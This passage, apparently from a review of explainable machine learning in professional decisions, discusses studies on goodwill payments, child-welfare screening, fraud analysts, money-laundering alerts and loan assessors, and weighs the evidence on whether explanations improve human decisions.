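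The evaluation does not show that assessors decide better or faster with the explanations, because the researchers did not time anyone or compare assessors who had explanations with assessors who saw only the recommendation. The researchers believe that involving staff in the design improved attitudes toward the system, so the meetings may have increased trust as much as the explanations did. BMW funded the study and employed two of its five authors, although the paper states that the company had no part in the design or analysis.

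The researchers kept the existing model and did not test a transparent one, though the comparison would have taken little work. On FICO's contest data, which had 23 inputs, additive models matched boosted trees. BMW's model has similarly few inputs (26), and most have an obvious meaning, so a transparent model might have been nearly as accurate.

### Sibyl and the language of child-welfare screeners

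A transparent model would still have needed work on its wording. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed an interface for social workers in a Colorado county who decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse. Their model, a weighted sum of 461 inputs, estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years and converts this to a score from 1 to 20. In a trial session with the score alone, one team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it.

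The researchers spent two days watching the screeners work without the model before designing anything. Teams spent five to ten minutes on a case, much of it weighing what they called risk factors against protective factors. The interface therefore shows the two side by side. It avoids the word "feature", which engineers use for an input, and the phrase "positive contribution", which sounds like good news to a screener but means a higher score to an engineer.

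The researchers made more changes after testing. The first version listed over 400 factors, many with almost no weight, so they cut the default view to ten. The model had one input for the child's age and others for each age group, so a screen could show being under one year old as very important and age as unimportant. The researchers merged such inputs and added up their contributions. They also replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings".

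Better wording could not fix every input. One participant saw that a child's risk score fell when two parents' birth dates were missing, and could not imagine why that would mean less risk. The weight may reflect how the agency collects data more than anything about the family. A design team that finds such an input should ask the model's developers whether it belongs in the model, because renaming it would only hide the problem.

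Thirteen screeners then used Sibyl on up to seven cases each, completing 73 analyses. They found the list of factors helpful in 92% of the analyses, but a page for testing "what if" questions helpful in only 16%, even though screeners had asked for this kind of information in interviews. People's stated preferences are evidently a weak guide to what they will use in a few minutes per case, and BMW's first survey measured only what people thought they would want.

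The two groups also disagreed about past cases. BMW's staff rated them useful. The screeners feared they would lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies, and the researchers dropped them from the decision screen. Both views make sense, because BMW wants to treat similar customers alike, while a child's safety should not depend on what happened to another family that looks similar in the data.

Screeners most often said they trusted the model because its score matched their own judgment. When they thought it was wrong about a case, they tended to disregard it entirely. Zytek and colleagues could not measure whether the explanations led to better decisions because they had replaced the families' data with artificial data for privacy.

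Some of the screeners' comments suggest what a reviewer needs besides a list of factors. One screener noticed that the tool's information did not match the written report, and another wanted to see the family's other reports. The mismatch may have come from the artificial data, but real records contain mistakes too, and a link from each factor to its source document lets a reviewer find them. Other screeners knew relevant facts that the model had not used, for example that a case was a matter for the police. An explanation screen can help by listing the kinds of facts missing from the model's data.

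### Stating how uncertain a recommendation is

A recommendation to pay 40% looks equally certain whether assessors have nearly always paid 40% in similar cases or have paid anything from 0 to 80%. Conformal prediction replaces the single figure with a range. The company takes, say, 1,000 past requests that it did not use to build the model and measures the gap between each recommendation and what the assessor paid. If the gap was at most 20 percentage points in about 900 of them, the screen can show a range of 20% to 60% around a recommendation of 40%. As long as new requests resemble the old ones, about nine in ten ranges will contain the percentage the assessor pays. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) cites work by Haas and Hüllermeier that applies the method to goodwill requests.

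The nine-in-ten rate is an average over all requests, so the range may be wrong much more often for a rare fault. The range also shows what an assessor would probably pay, which may differ from what BMW should pay. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider it unclear how valuable such ranges are to decision makers, because the guarantee isn't simply related to people's goals or to how they use the range. The range might at least help an assessor judge how unusual a disagreement is. If it runs from 20% to 60%, paying 50% is ordinary, but a decision to pay 90% is worth checking again.

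### Recording why the assessor disagrees

Before BMW's model had explanations, assessors who disagreed with it could say little more than that the percentage seemed wrong. Developers cannot do much with such feedback, which Haas and colleagues give as one reason for adding explanations. Their description of the new software does not mention a form for recording disagreements. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on automated business processes, treats people as a source of explanations too. A manager can justify an override in a note, and staff can give the system feedback through structured forms.

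A form for goodwill requests could offer four reasons, each with a different consequence:

| Reason the assessor selects | Who acts on it | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in the record is wrong | Assessor or dealer | The record, after which the system runs the model again |
| An important fact is not among the model's inputs | Assessor, then IT specialists if it recurs | This decision, and perhaps later the model's inputs |
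| A factor counts too much or too little | Business specialists | The model, if similar requests show the same problem |
| The recommendation conflicts with current policy | Business specialists | The rules, or the past decisions used to fit the model |

Without these categories, developers might treat every override as a model error. If an assessor raised a payment because a dealer forgot to enter a service visit, refitting the model to that payment would train it to recommend higher payments for people who skip services.

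The records also misrepresent the model's accuracy. Suppose a panel of senior assessors agrees on the right answers to 100 requests, and the model gets 80 of them right. The assessors on duty correct 8 of its 20 errors but also override 5 of its correct recommendations. They accept the other 87 recommendations, 12 of which are wrong. If the company counts every accepted recommendation as correct, it will measure the model's accuracy as 87% instead of 80%. If it refits the model to the final decisions, it will train the model on those 12 errors and the 5 that the assessors added.

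If the form asks assessors for a reason only when they disagree with the recommendation, busy assessors will agree more often because it saves time. Asking for one click whether they agree or disagree would reduce this effect. Overrides may also favor customers whose dealers write persuasive letters. To learn what assessors would decide without the model's influence, the company can withhold the recommendation on a small random sample of requests and compare the results. Two assessors should judge some of these requests, since their disagreements show how consistent human decisions are.

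Explanations can also expose older biases. Haas and colleagues noticed that being able to analyze the recommendations led staff to discuss possible biases in the human decisions the model had learned from.

### Fitting the system to the people who use it

An assessor may not use even a good form if her manager rewards speed or has never told her when she may depart from the model. Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, tested how much such working conditions matter in a field experiment with sales staff at a multinational pharmaceutical company. They classified the staff by cognitive style as "adaptors", who generally prefer to work within established procedures, or "innovators", who prefer to change them.

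The Stockholm School of Economics press release *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent* describes an experiment with three groups. A control group worked as usual, a second group received a standard version of an AI tool, and a third received the same tool with work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives matched to each person's style. The third group booked 40% more meetings with doctors and other decision-makers and sold 16% more, while the second booked 20% fewer meetings and sold 20% less.

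The researchers attribute the losses to role conflicts and unclear responsibilities. The University of Geneva's summary of the research, *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction*, adds that part of the gains came from people using the tailored system more. The researchers changed four conditions together, so the group results cannot be used to tell which one mattered most. The experiment did not test explanations, but unlike the studies at BMW and in Colorado, it had a control group and measured results.

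The losses are the more useful warning for a company like BMW, because adding a tool to people's work without settling who decides what can leave them worse off. BMW's researchers grouped people by job, and the second survey included only 11 model users, too few to show whether assessors with different working styles need different arrangements.

### One goodwill request on two screens

In this invented example, a gearbox control unit has failed in a car that is six years and two months old and has covered 92,000 kilometers. The new part costs 2,400 euros, and the dealer asks BMW to pay 70% of it. The model recommends 40%, compared with an average recommendation of 50%. The old screen shows the model's inputs under the names engineers gave them, and the new one applies the design choices above.

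| Part of the screen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | PARTS = 0.4 | The dealer asks for 70%. The model recommends 40%. |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | Assessors usually pay between 20% and 60% when the model recommends 40%. |
| Reasons to pay less | SVC_GAP = True (−12), AGE_GT_72 = True (−7), VEH_AGE_M = 74 (−6) | The car is six years and two months old. The record has no service in its third year. |
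| Reasons to pay more | PART_CLASS_07 = True (+14), MILEAGE = 92000 (+4) | The faulty part is a gearbox control unit. The car has covered 92,000 kilometers. |
| Other inputs | 21 more rows (−3 in total) | One link to the full list, with amounts |
| Source documents | Nothing | Links to the service history, the repair estimate and the dealer's letter |
| Missing facts | Nothing | The model has no data on earlier complaints or on what the dealer promised. |
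| Response | Accept or change | Accept or change, and select a reason either way |

On the old screen, the missing service is the strongest reason to pay less. The new screen combines the two inputs for age, which together take off 13 points, so age comes first. The new wording does not explain why a gearbox control unit counts in the customer's favor, because the model contains only a pattern in past payments. A more convincing sentence would add a reason that played no part in the calculation.

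The assessor doubts that the owner skipped a service, opens the service history, and finds an unrecorded invoice from an independent workshop. She corrects the record and reruns the model, which now recommends 60%. The change is larger than the 12 points on the old screen because a SHAP value is one input's share of the gap between this recommendation and the average, and does not predict what happens when that input changes.

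She then reads in the dealer's letter that the customer had complained of rough gear changes while the car was still under warranty, and that the dealer had told him to wait. She pays the full 70%, selects "an important fact is not among the model's inputs", and adds a sentence about the complaint. If other assessors record the same reason in fifty more requests, the business specialists can ask the IT team to add complaints made under warranty to the model's inputs.

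## Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts at an online merchant measured whether explanations improved the analysts' decisions. The researchers at BMW and in Colorado learned what people thought of explanations but could not measure their effect on decisions. Both experiments used real transactions with known outcomes and included an arm in which analysts saw the model's score without an explanation. The first experiment suggested that explanations help a little, but the second found no sign of this, although the analysts, the model and the explanation methods were the same.

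### The merchant's review band

The merchant, a large unnamed retailer, uses a random forest to score each transaction for fraud risk from 0 to 1000. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system approves transactions that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts decide the ones in between, along with any that the merchant's own rules send to them regardless of score. In a dataset of 231,362 transactions from autumn 2019, the system automatically approved 82.1% and declined 3.2%.

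The analyst sees more than a hundred details about the purchase, including the addresses, the items bought, the location and type of device, and the history of the card or account. If she approves a fraudulent purchase, the merchant loses the goods and has to refund the card's owner. If she declines an honest one, the merchant may lose the sale and perhaps the customer. She can also escalate a doubtful case to a senior analyst, who does more research or contacts the customer.

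### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, gave three experienced analysts 1,300 transactions from the review band, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first decided 200 transactions from the data alone, then 200 from the data and the model's score, and finally 300 with each of three kinds of explanation: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree and credits each input with the changes in the prediction at the points where the tree uses that input. Each explanation listed six inputs in plain language, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

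| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds declined | Honest purchases declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds |

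The analysts were slowest and most accurate with the data alone. The score cut their time by a quarter but reduced their accuracy to about that of a coin toss. Explanations recovered between half and four fifths of the lost accuracy.

None of those recoveries was statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described them as if they were. Jesus and colleagues had chosen the number of transactions to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 9 points. They also used a lenient standard and counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in ten. The drop in accuracy from showing the score meets that standard (p = 0.08) but not the more common threshold of one in twenty.

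After each explanation, the analysts rated how useful it was. They gave TreeInterpreter the most positive ratings, although they were less accurate with it than with the other two methods. They liked LIME least, possibly because it was repetitive. One input appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations, whereas TreeInterpreter's most common input appeared in 45.3%. The methods also gave different reasons for the same score, as they did in Blattner and Spiess's tests on credit models. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than a quarter of their six inputs.

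### A second experiment at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first experiment, first circulated their results in 2022. They believed the earlier test differed from the analysts' daily work in ways that could change the result. Only about 15% of the transactions analysts review are fraudulent, so the new sample kept that rate. The same three analysts judged 500 new transactions in each arm, and this time they could escalate them.

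The researchers also added two arms with fake explanations, which served as placebos. One showed analysts inputs picked at random, and the other showed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address or the seconds in the time of purchase. If analysts did better with SHAP than with the score alone, but did just as well with a random list, the benefit would have come from seeing any explanation at all, not from the content of the SHAP explanations.

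### Percent Dollar Regret

Accuracy counts a missed fraud of 20 dollars the same as one of 2,000, and the same as a wrongly declined purchase. The researchers therefore judged decisions by Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), the share of attainable revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{realized revenue}}{\text{possible revenue}} = \frac{\sum_i \bigl[\mathbf{1}(y_i=0,\hat{y}_i=1)(\beta+\delta\lambda) + \mathbf{1}(y_i=1,\hat{y}_i=0)\,\alpha\bigr]\,v_i}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(y_i=0)(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

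Here *v*ᵢ is the value of transaction *i* in dollars. *y*ᵢ is 1 if the transaction is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest, and *ŷ*ᵢ is 1 if the analyst declines it and 0 if she approves it. The symbol **1**(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The four parameters are:

- λ = 3, the future business expected from an honest customer, as a multiple of this purchase
- β = 0.5, the chance that a wrongly declined customer gives up on the purchase instead of paying another way
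- δ = 0.1, the chance that she never comes back
- α = 3, the cost of a missed fraud as a multiple of its value, including refunds, fees, and the risk of attracting more fraud

The paper lists α as −3 because a missed fraud reduces revenue. But the formula adds up losses, so α must be +3 there.

With these values, approving an honest purchase of 100 dollars is worth 400 dollars to the merchant, 100 now and 300 later. Declining it costs 80 dollars on average, 50 from this sale and 30 from future ones. Approving a fraudulent purchase of 100 dollars costs 300. To minimize regret, an analyst should therefore decline any purchase with more than a 21% chance of fraud, since 0.21 × 300 roughly equals 0.79 × 80. To maximize accuracy, the threshold would be 50%.

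In this invented example, two analysts judge the same four transactions:

| Transaction | Analyst A | Loss | Analyst B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, $400 | Approves | $0 | Approves | $0 |
| Honest, $60 | Approves | $0 | Declines | $48 |
| Honest, $40 | Approves | $0 | Declines | $32 |
| Fraudulent, $200 | Approves | $600 | Declines | $0 |
| **Correct decisions** | **3 of 4** | | **2 of 4** | |
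| **Total loss** | | **$600** | | **$80** |

The honest purchases total 500 dollars, so the possible revenue is 4 × 500 = 2,000 dollars. Analyst A's regret is 600/2,000 = 30%, and Analyst B's is 80/2,000 = 4%. B is therefore worth far more to the merchant, even though A is more accurate.

Regret has to be read together with time because the researchers assumed that a senior analyst always decides an escalated case correctly but needs 600 seconds to do so. An analyst who escalated all four transactions would have no regret but would use 40 minutes of a senior colleague's time. The researchers set the parameters after the experiment, using the merchant's data and the analysts' advice. They report that their findings remained stable when they varied these parameters.

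### No measurable gain from explanations

The last column in the results table, calculated from the paper's figures, is the average time minus the 600 seconds for each escalation. This is roughly the time that analysts themselves spent on a transaction.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time | Without escalation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
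| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51 seconds | 38 seconds |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 58 seconds | 42 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 66 seconds | 49 seconds |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67 seconds | 48 seconds |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56 seconds | 49 seconds |
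| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62 seconds | 53 seconds |

No explanation method differed significantly from the score alone in regret, accuracy or escalations. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, much like Analyst A in the example. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here because someone who approved every transaction would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any arm. If fraudulent and honest purchases had the same average value, approving everything would have meant a regret of about 13%, so the analysts did save the merchant money.

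The score cut the analysts' average time per transaction by 28 seconds, mostly because they escalated less often. Without the escalation penalty, the time fell by only 6 seconds. SHAP and TreeInterpreter added 16 and 14 seconds to the average, and most of that increase remains without the penalty. The analysts apparently took the time to read the lists, but they spent at least as long on lists of irrelevant facts.

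They also became more confident without deciding better. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. Real explanations raised this by more than 10 points over the score alone. The analysts could evidently tell real explanations from fake ones, because they rated the information on the screens with fakes as worse than the data alone, although those screens contained the same data plus the score. Yet their regret with random inputs was 9.0%, practically the same as with the score alone, and the real explanations did not measurably change the quality of their decisions either.

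In interviews afterwards, the analysts said they wanted explanations to make the relevant details stand out, instead of adding six more lines to the many they already had to read. They also wanted to know how the highlighted inputs had related to past decisions, so that they could learn when to trust those inputs.

### Why the first experiment looked better for explanations

The artificial fraud rate accounts for part of the difference between the experiments. Jesus and colleagues report the shares of frauds and honest purchases that analysts declined in each arm of the first experiment, so we can estimate the analysts' accuracy if only 15% of the transactions had been fraudulent. With data alone, analysts declined 35.9% of frauds and approved 84.3% of honest purchases, which gives an accuracy of 0.15 × 35.9% + 0.85 × 84.3% = 77.0%.

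| What the analysts saw | First experiment, 50% fraud | First experiment, recalculated for 15% fraud | Second experiment, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

The recalculation assumes that analysts would have treated each transaction the same way at the lower fraud rate, and it leaves out escalation. Even so, four of the five estimates are within 3 points of the second experiment's results. Data alone is no longer the most accurate arm, so its earlier lead depended on a sample with more than three times the usual amount of fraud.

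The exception is the arm with the score alone, where the estimate is 10 points too low. Explanations appeared to help in the first experiment because they were compared with this arm, in which analysts did unusually badly on 200 transactions. Jesus and colleagues suggested that scores in the review band are too uncertain to help, but the scores were just as uncertain in the second experiment, where analysts were more accurate with them. Chance may explain some of the gap. A company that had run only the first experiment could have concluded that it should never show a score without an explanation.

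### Three analysts and one merchant

Both experiments used the same three analysts, the only ones available for this system, so the researchers could randomly assign transactions to the arms but not people. After the researchers adjusted for analyst and purchase amount, the delays from SHAP and TreeInterpreter stayed at about 16 and 14 seconds, so it is unlikely that one slow analyst caused them. This result does not show how newly hired analysts, who have fewer habits of their own, would use explanations.

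Another weakness is that the arms ran in a fixed order. Analysts always started with the data, then got the score, and then the explanations, so they had more practice by the later screens. In the second experiment, they saw the SHAP explanations first and the fake ones last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by the time the analysts saw the fake ones, they had learned to ignore unhelpful lists, which may be why they escalated more with SHAP than with random inputs.

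The analysts also got no feedback on their decisions. They told the researchers that in their normal work they improve by finding out how cases turned out. With such feedback, they might have learned which explanations deserved attention.

The second experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit either. Each arm had 500 transactions, 15% of them fraudulent, so it contained only about 75 frauds. A later reanalysis of the data gives 90% confidence intervals of 7.8% to 11.6% for regret with SHAP and 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone. SHAP could therefore have reduced the merchant's regret by 2 percentage points, about a fifth of the total, or raised it by 3, without the experiment detecting the change. All three methods produced a list of six inputs as the explanation, so the experiment did not test whether counterfactuals or similar past cases would have helped.

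### Replacing the analysts with simulated users

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) did the reanalysis in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* to look for a cheaper way to test explanations. They replaced the analyst with a simulated user, a second model that receives the same information. For each explanation method, they trained a random forest to recognize fraud from the transaction data, the original model's score and the explanation. Each simulated user learned from 1,000 transactions with known outcomes and then judged the 500 that the analysts had judged in that arm. Another simulated user got no explanation. If an explanation makes fraud easier to recognize, the simulated user that receives it should have less regret than the one without.

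| What the user saw | Regret of the original model alone | Regret of the simulated user | Regret of the analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and score | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| With LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| With SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The differences in the simulated users' results could be due to chance, which matches the experiment's finding that no method beat the score alone. Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence that simulations can help choose which explanations to test on people. The evidence is weak, because a simulation that could never detect a useful explanation would have produced the same result. A better test would use a task in which explanations are known to help people.

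The original model's regret varies between arms because each contained different transactions. Those in the LIME arm were the hardest for the model, which may partly explain why the analysts did worst there. Compared with the model on the same transactions, the analysts reduced regret by 4.8 points with LIME and 4.1 with the score alone, but by only 1.2 with SHAP and 0.2 with TreeInterpreter. These differences are also uncertain, but they don't suggest that hard transactions hid a general benefit from explanations.

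The simulated users were poor at predicting the analysts' decisions on individual transactions, and did no better than the original score. But when they disagreed with the analysts, the merchant might have done better to follow them. Across the three explanation arms, the analysts approved 145 transactions that the simulated users had classified as fraudulent, and 54 of these (37%) were fraudulent. The analysts declined 119 that the simulated users had classified as honest, and 13 of these (11%) were fraudulent. The merchant should decline purchases with more than a 21% chance of fraud, so it would probably have lost less by following the simulated users in both groups, unless the frauds were unusually small or large.

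The merchant might therefore gain more from a second model, trained on the outcomes of cases in the review band, than from explanations of the first model. The simulated users had learned from 1,000 correct answers, while the analysts received none during the experiment. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) similarly examines whether disagreement between an AI agent and a fraud model can be used to select cases for human review.

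Martin and colleagues also simulated a screen that shows only the score and the explanation. Such a screen could save the analyst a lot of reading, because it leaves out the rest of the transaction. With TreeInterpreter, regret barely changed, from 7.1% to 7.2%. It rose from 8.1% to 9.7% with SHAP, which could be due to chance, and from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME, which was statistically significant.

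It would also prevent the analyst from noticing a suspicious detail that the model had overlooked or an error in the data, which is one of the main reasons for having an analyst. When the researchers asked the analysts to rate the importance of each input from 0 to 4, the inputs in explanations of fraudulent transactions averaged only a little over 2. For honest transactions, the averages were below 1.3. The analysts explained that no single detail stands out when a purchase is legitimate, so a list of six inputs may be a poor way to show that nothing is wrong.

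### Tests in money-laundering review

Banks have similar teams for money laundering. Their software raises alerts, and analysts decide which accounts to investigate or report to the authorities. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) points out that regulators increasingly expect a bank to be able to trace why it closed an alert as well as why it escalated one. An explanation could therefore be useful in the record even if it did not improve the analyst's decision. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a design in which each alert comes with its three largest SHAP contributions and a comparison with the account's behavior over the previous 30 days, in a form that analysts can copy into their report. Its staffing estimates assume 20 minutes per alert, a figure the paper labels as hypothetical.

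In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators at a financial technology company rated suspicious activity reports that an AI system had drafted. They gave the drafts 70% for completeness and estimated the time savings at 61%. The fraud analysts grew more confident without making better decisions, so a bank should time the work and check the finished reports before relying on such judgments.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, report results from live use at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Their system looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. A model scores each customer on 280 inputs, SHAP finds the ten that most affected the score, and a language model turns them into a short text for the bank's three analysts. An early version showed the SHAP values as a diagram, which the analysts found slow to read. They said the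 text took less effort and helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible.

Under the old system of fixed rules, the analysts confirmed 61% of 211 alerts a month, or about 129 mules. With the new system, they confirmed 89% of 302, or about 269. The bank changed the model and the explanation together, so their effects cannot be separated. The model probably accounts for most of the improvement because it selects the accounts that analysts see. Amarasinghe and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier experiment, which compared how five anesthesiologists performed when they had both a prediction and an explanation with how they performed when they had neither.

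OCBC's measure has the same weakness as BMW's, which counts a recommendation as correct whenever an assessor accepts it. OCBC counts an alert as a success when an analyst confirms it, so a persuasive text that led the analyst to confirm an innocent customer as a money mule would raise the bank's success rate. The bank then retrains the model on the confirmed cases.

The texts contain mistakes. Evaluators scored texts from three language models on 20 alerts, and the model the bank chose got 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Common errors across the three models included overstating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio between money coming in and going out. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the evaluation did not cover what the language model writes about wrongly flagged customers, for whom a convincing text could do the most harm.

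OCBC could measure the effect of the texts by withholding them from a random half of its alerts and having a second analyst, who has not seen the text, check a sample of the confirmed cases. At the reported rate, analysts reject only about 33 alerts a month, or about 17 in each half, so it would take many months to learn whether the texts make analysts miss innocent customers.

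## Bankers, loan assessors and recruiters with the final say

Three fraud analysts at one merchant are too few to show how professionals in general use a model's advice. Larger experiments have tested bankers, loan assessors, recruiters and employment counselors, who could all overrule the model. The loan assessors made better decisions than the model alone, but the bankers did not. The recruiters passed on a discriminatory model's bias, and some explanations made the counselors' decisions worse.

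### Investment advice with a banker's name on it

In 2021, one of Germany's largest savings banks was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans to strangers. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared advice on such loans from an AI alone with advice from a banker who saw the AI's assessment and decided the final advice.

The AI was a neural network trained on about 1.06 million past loans. It used seven inputs, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. In a test set, it correctly predicted whether a loan would default 73% of the time. Twenty-seven experienced bankers each judged ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating, but not its recommendation or reasons. The researchers picked one initial and one final recommendation at random and paid ten euros for each that was correct.

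The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases, so they did not simply copy it. Their advice was on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The paper concludes that a banker in the loop "does not compromise the quality of the advice". But the study included only 27 bankers, so the true effect could range from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2.

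The researchers then tested the advice on 130 customers in two branches. For each of ten loans, customers had 100 euros to invest or keep, and decided once before seeing the advice and once after. Some customers, drawn by lottery, received the real result of one decision. The AI's advice went to 45 customers, and 42 received the advice of a banker who had worked with the AI. The other 43 received the same banker's advice without being told that the banker had used an AI. Both the AI and the bankers were right on seven of the ten loans.

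On the four loans where the AI alone and the banker gave identical advice, customers followed it 68% of the time when it came from the AI and 79% when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers' first decisions. It was 21 points for the riskier loans and 9 for the safer ones, though the gap for the safer loans could be due to chance. Customers who thought the banker had worked without an AI followed the advice about as often as those who knew of the AI, so the idea of combining a person with a machine probably didn't persuade them.

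Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison online with 87 people, giving everyone the same advice with the same stated accuracy of 70%. The gap shrank to 7 points. These participants had expected bankers working alone to be right less than 70% of the time, so a belief that bankers were more accurate does not seem to explain why they followed the banker. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, meaning people felt more comfortable relying on a human. The evidence for this is weaker, because participants rated their trust only after making their decisions.

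Greater willingness to follow advice helps customers only if the advice is good. Suppose the advice is right in a share *q* of cases, and the extra 15.5 points of compliance are spread evenly over right and wrong advice. The share of correct decisions then changes by

$$15.5 \times (2q - 1) \text{ percentage points}$$

With *q* at 0.7, as in the experiment, customers make about 6 more correct decisions in every 100. With *q* at 0.5 they gain nothing, and with *q* at 0.4 they make 3 more mistakes. When the advice is poor, adding a banker would therefore harm a bank's customers more than leaving the advice to the AI.

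The paper reports that customers' payoffs were 45% higher with a banker involved, but this figure comes from a logarithmic scale, which gives a total loss much more weight than it has in euros. If a defaulted loan paid back nothing, avoiding such a loss in 8 of every 100 decisions would produce the same 45% but raise the average payoff by only about 8 euros per 100 euros at stake.

The customers also received better advice than they might in practice. For each loan, the researchers took the recommendation that most of the bankers had given and presented it as one banker's. Using the majority recommendation can cancel out some individual errors that would remain in a single banker's advice.

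### Microloan assessors who rethought a case

In another field experiment, the assessors did improve on the AI. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran the experiment with a large Asian microloan company and varied how much information the assessors had, whether they worked with the AI, and whether they saw its explanations.

Some assessors saw 12 common facts about an applicant, such as income, home ownership and payment history. Others saw about 60 more, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, spending on online games, and how often the applicant visited shopping malls or hospitals. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), an article from Lu's university, gives these default rates:

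| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Assessors with the larger set of facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the larger set of facts | 5.2% |
| Assessors with the larger set of facts and the AI's explanation | 3.1% |

The assessors in the last row, who had both the extra facts and the explanation, had 21 fewer defaults per 1,000 approved loans than the AI alone. Assessors with only one of the two could not improve on the AI.

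Lu and Zhang explain this with a psychological theory that distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. A long file makes the task hard enough that an assessor slows down. She can then compare her own reasoning with the explanation. When the explanation includes an input she would not normally consider, she links it to other facts in the file that the model overlooked, which may show that the model made a mistake.

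The company's AI relied heavily on gaming, which is more common among men, and this put women at a disadvantage. Suppose it scores a woman poorly because she buys no online games. An assessor with only 12 facts about her has little to check this against, but one with 70 may notice her regular purchases and stable daily routine, and conclude that gaming is a proxy for something the file shows more directly. Assessors who saw the explanation tended to reduce the bias against women.

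The assessors were unexpectedly most useful when the facts of a case did not form a consistent pattern. According to a summary by Lu and Zhang, they corrected the machine's errors in these cases, while the machine could manage borderline ones. If this finding holds elsewhere, a bank should also send its reviewers some applications with contradictory facts from outside the review band.

The theory has to explain why the fraud analysts showed no measurable gain, even though they had more than a hundred details as well as an explanation. The reason may be that those analysts knew their screens well, whereas most of the additional facts were new to the loan assessors. The researchers inferred the assessors' thinking from patterns in their decisions rather than observing it directly.

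The default rate is also an incomplete measure because it covers only approved loans. Suppose an AI approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 5.2% default, and a more cautious assessor approves 600, of whom 3.1% default. The assessor avoids 23 defaults but turns away 177 people who would have repaid. Her decisions would earn the lender about 58,000 euros less than the AI's, based on the earlier FICO example's figures of 9,000 euros lost per default and 1,500 earned per repaid loan.

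In the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that assessors in his later field experiment wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers when they worked with the algorithm, without approving significantly more who went on to default. Showing them the algorithm's main reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with it, but made their overrides more selective and more often correct. They did best when they overrode it because its reasons contradicted each other. Assessors who disagreed too often made decisions worse. The interview gives no effect sizes.

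### Oversight of a discriminatory AI

An assessor can reduce a model's bias, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that professionals do not reliably do so. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

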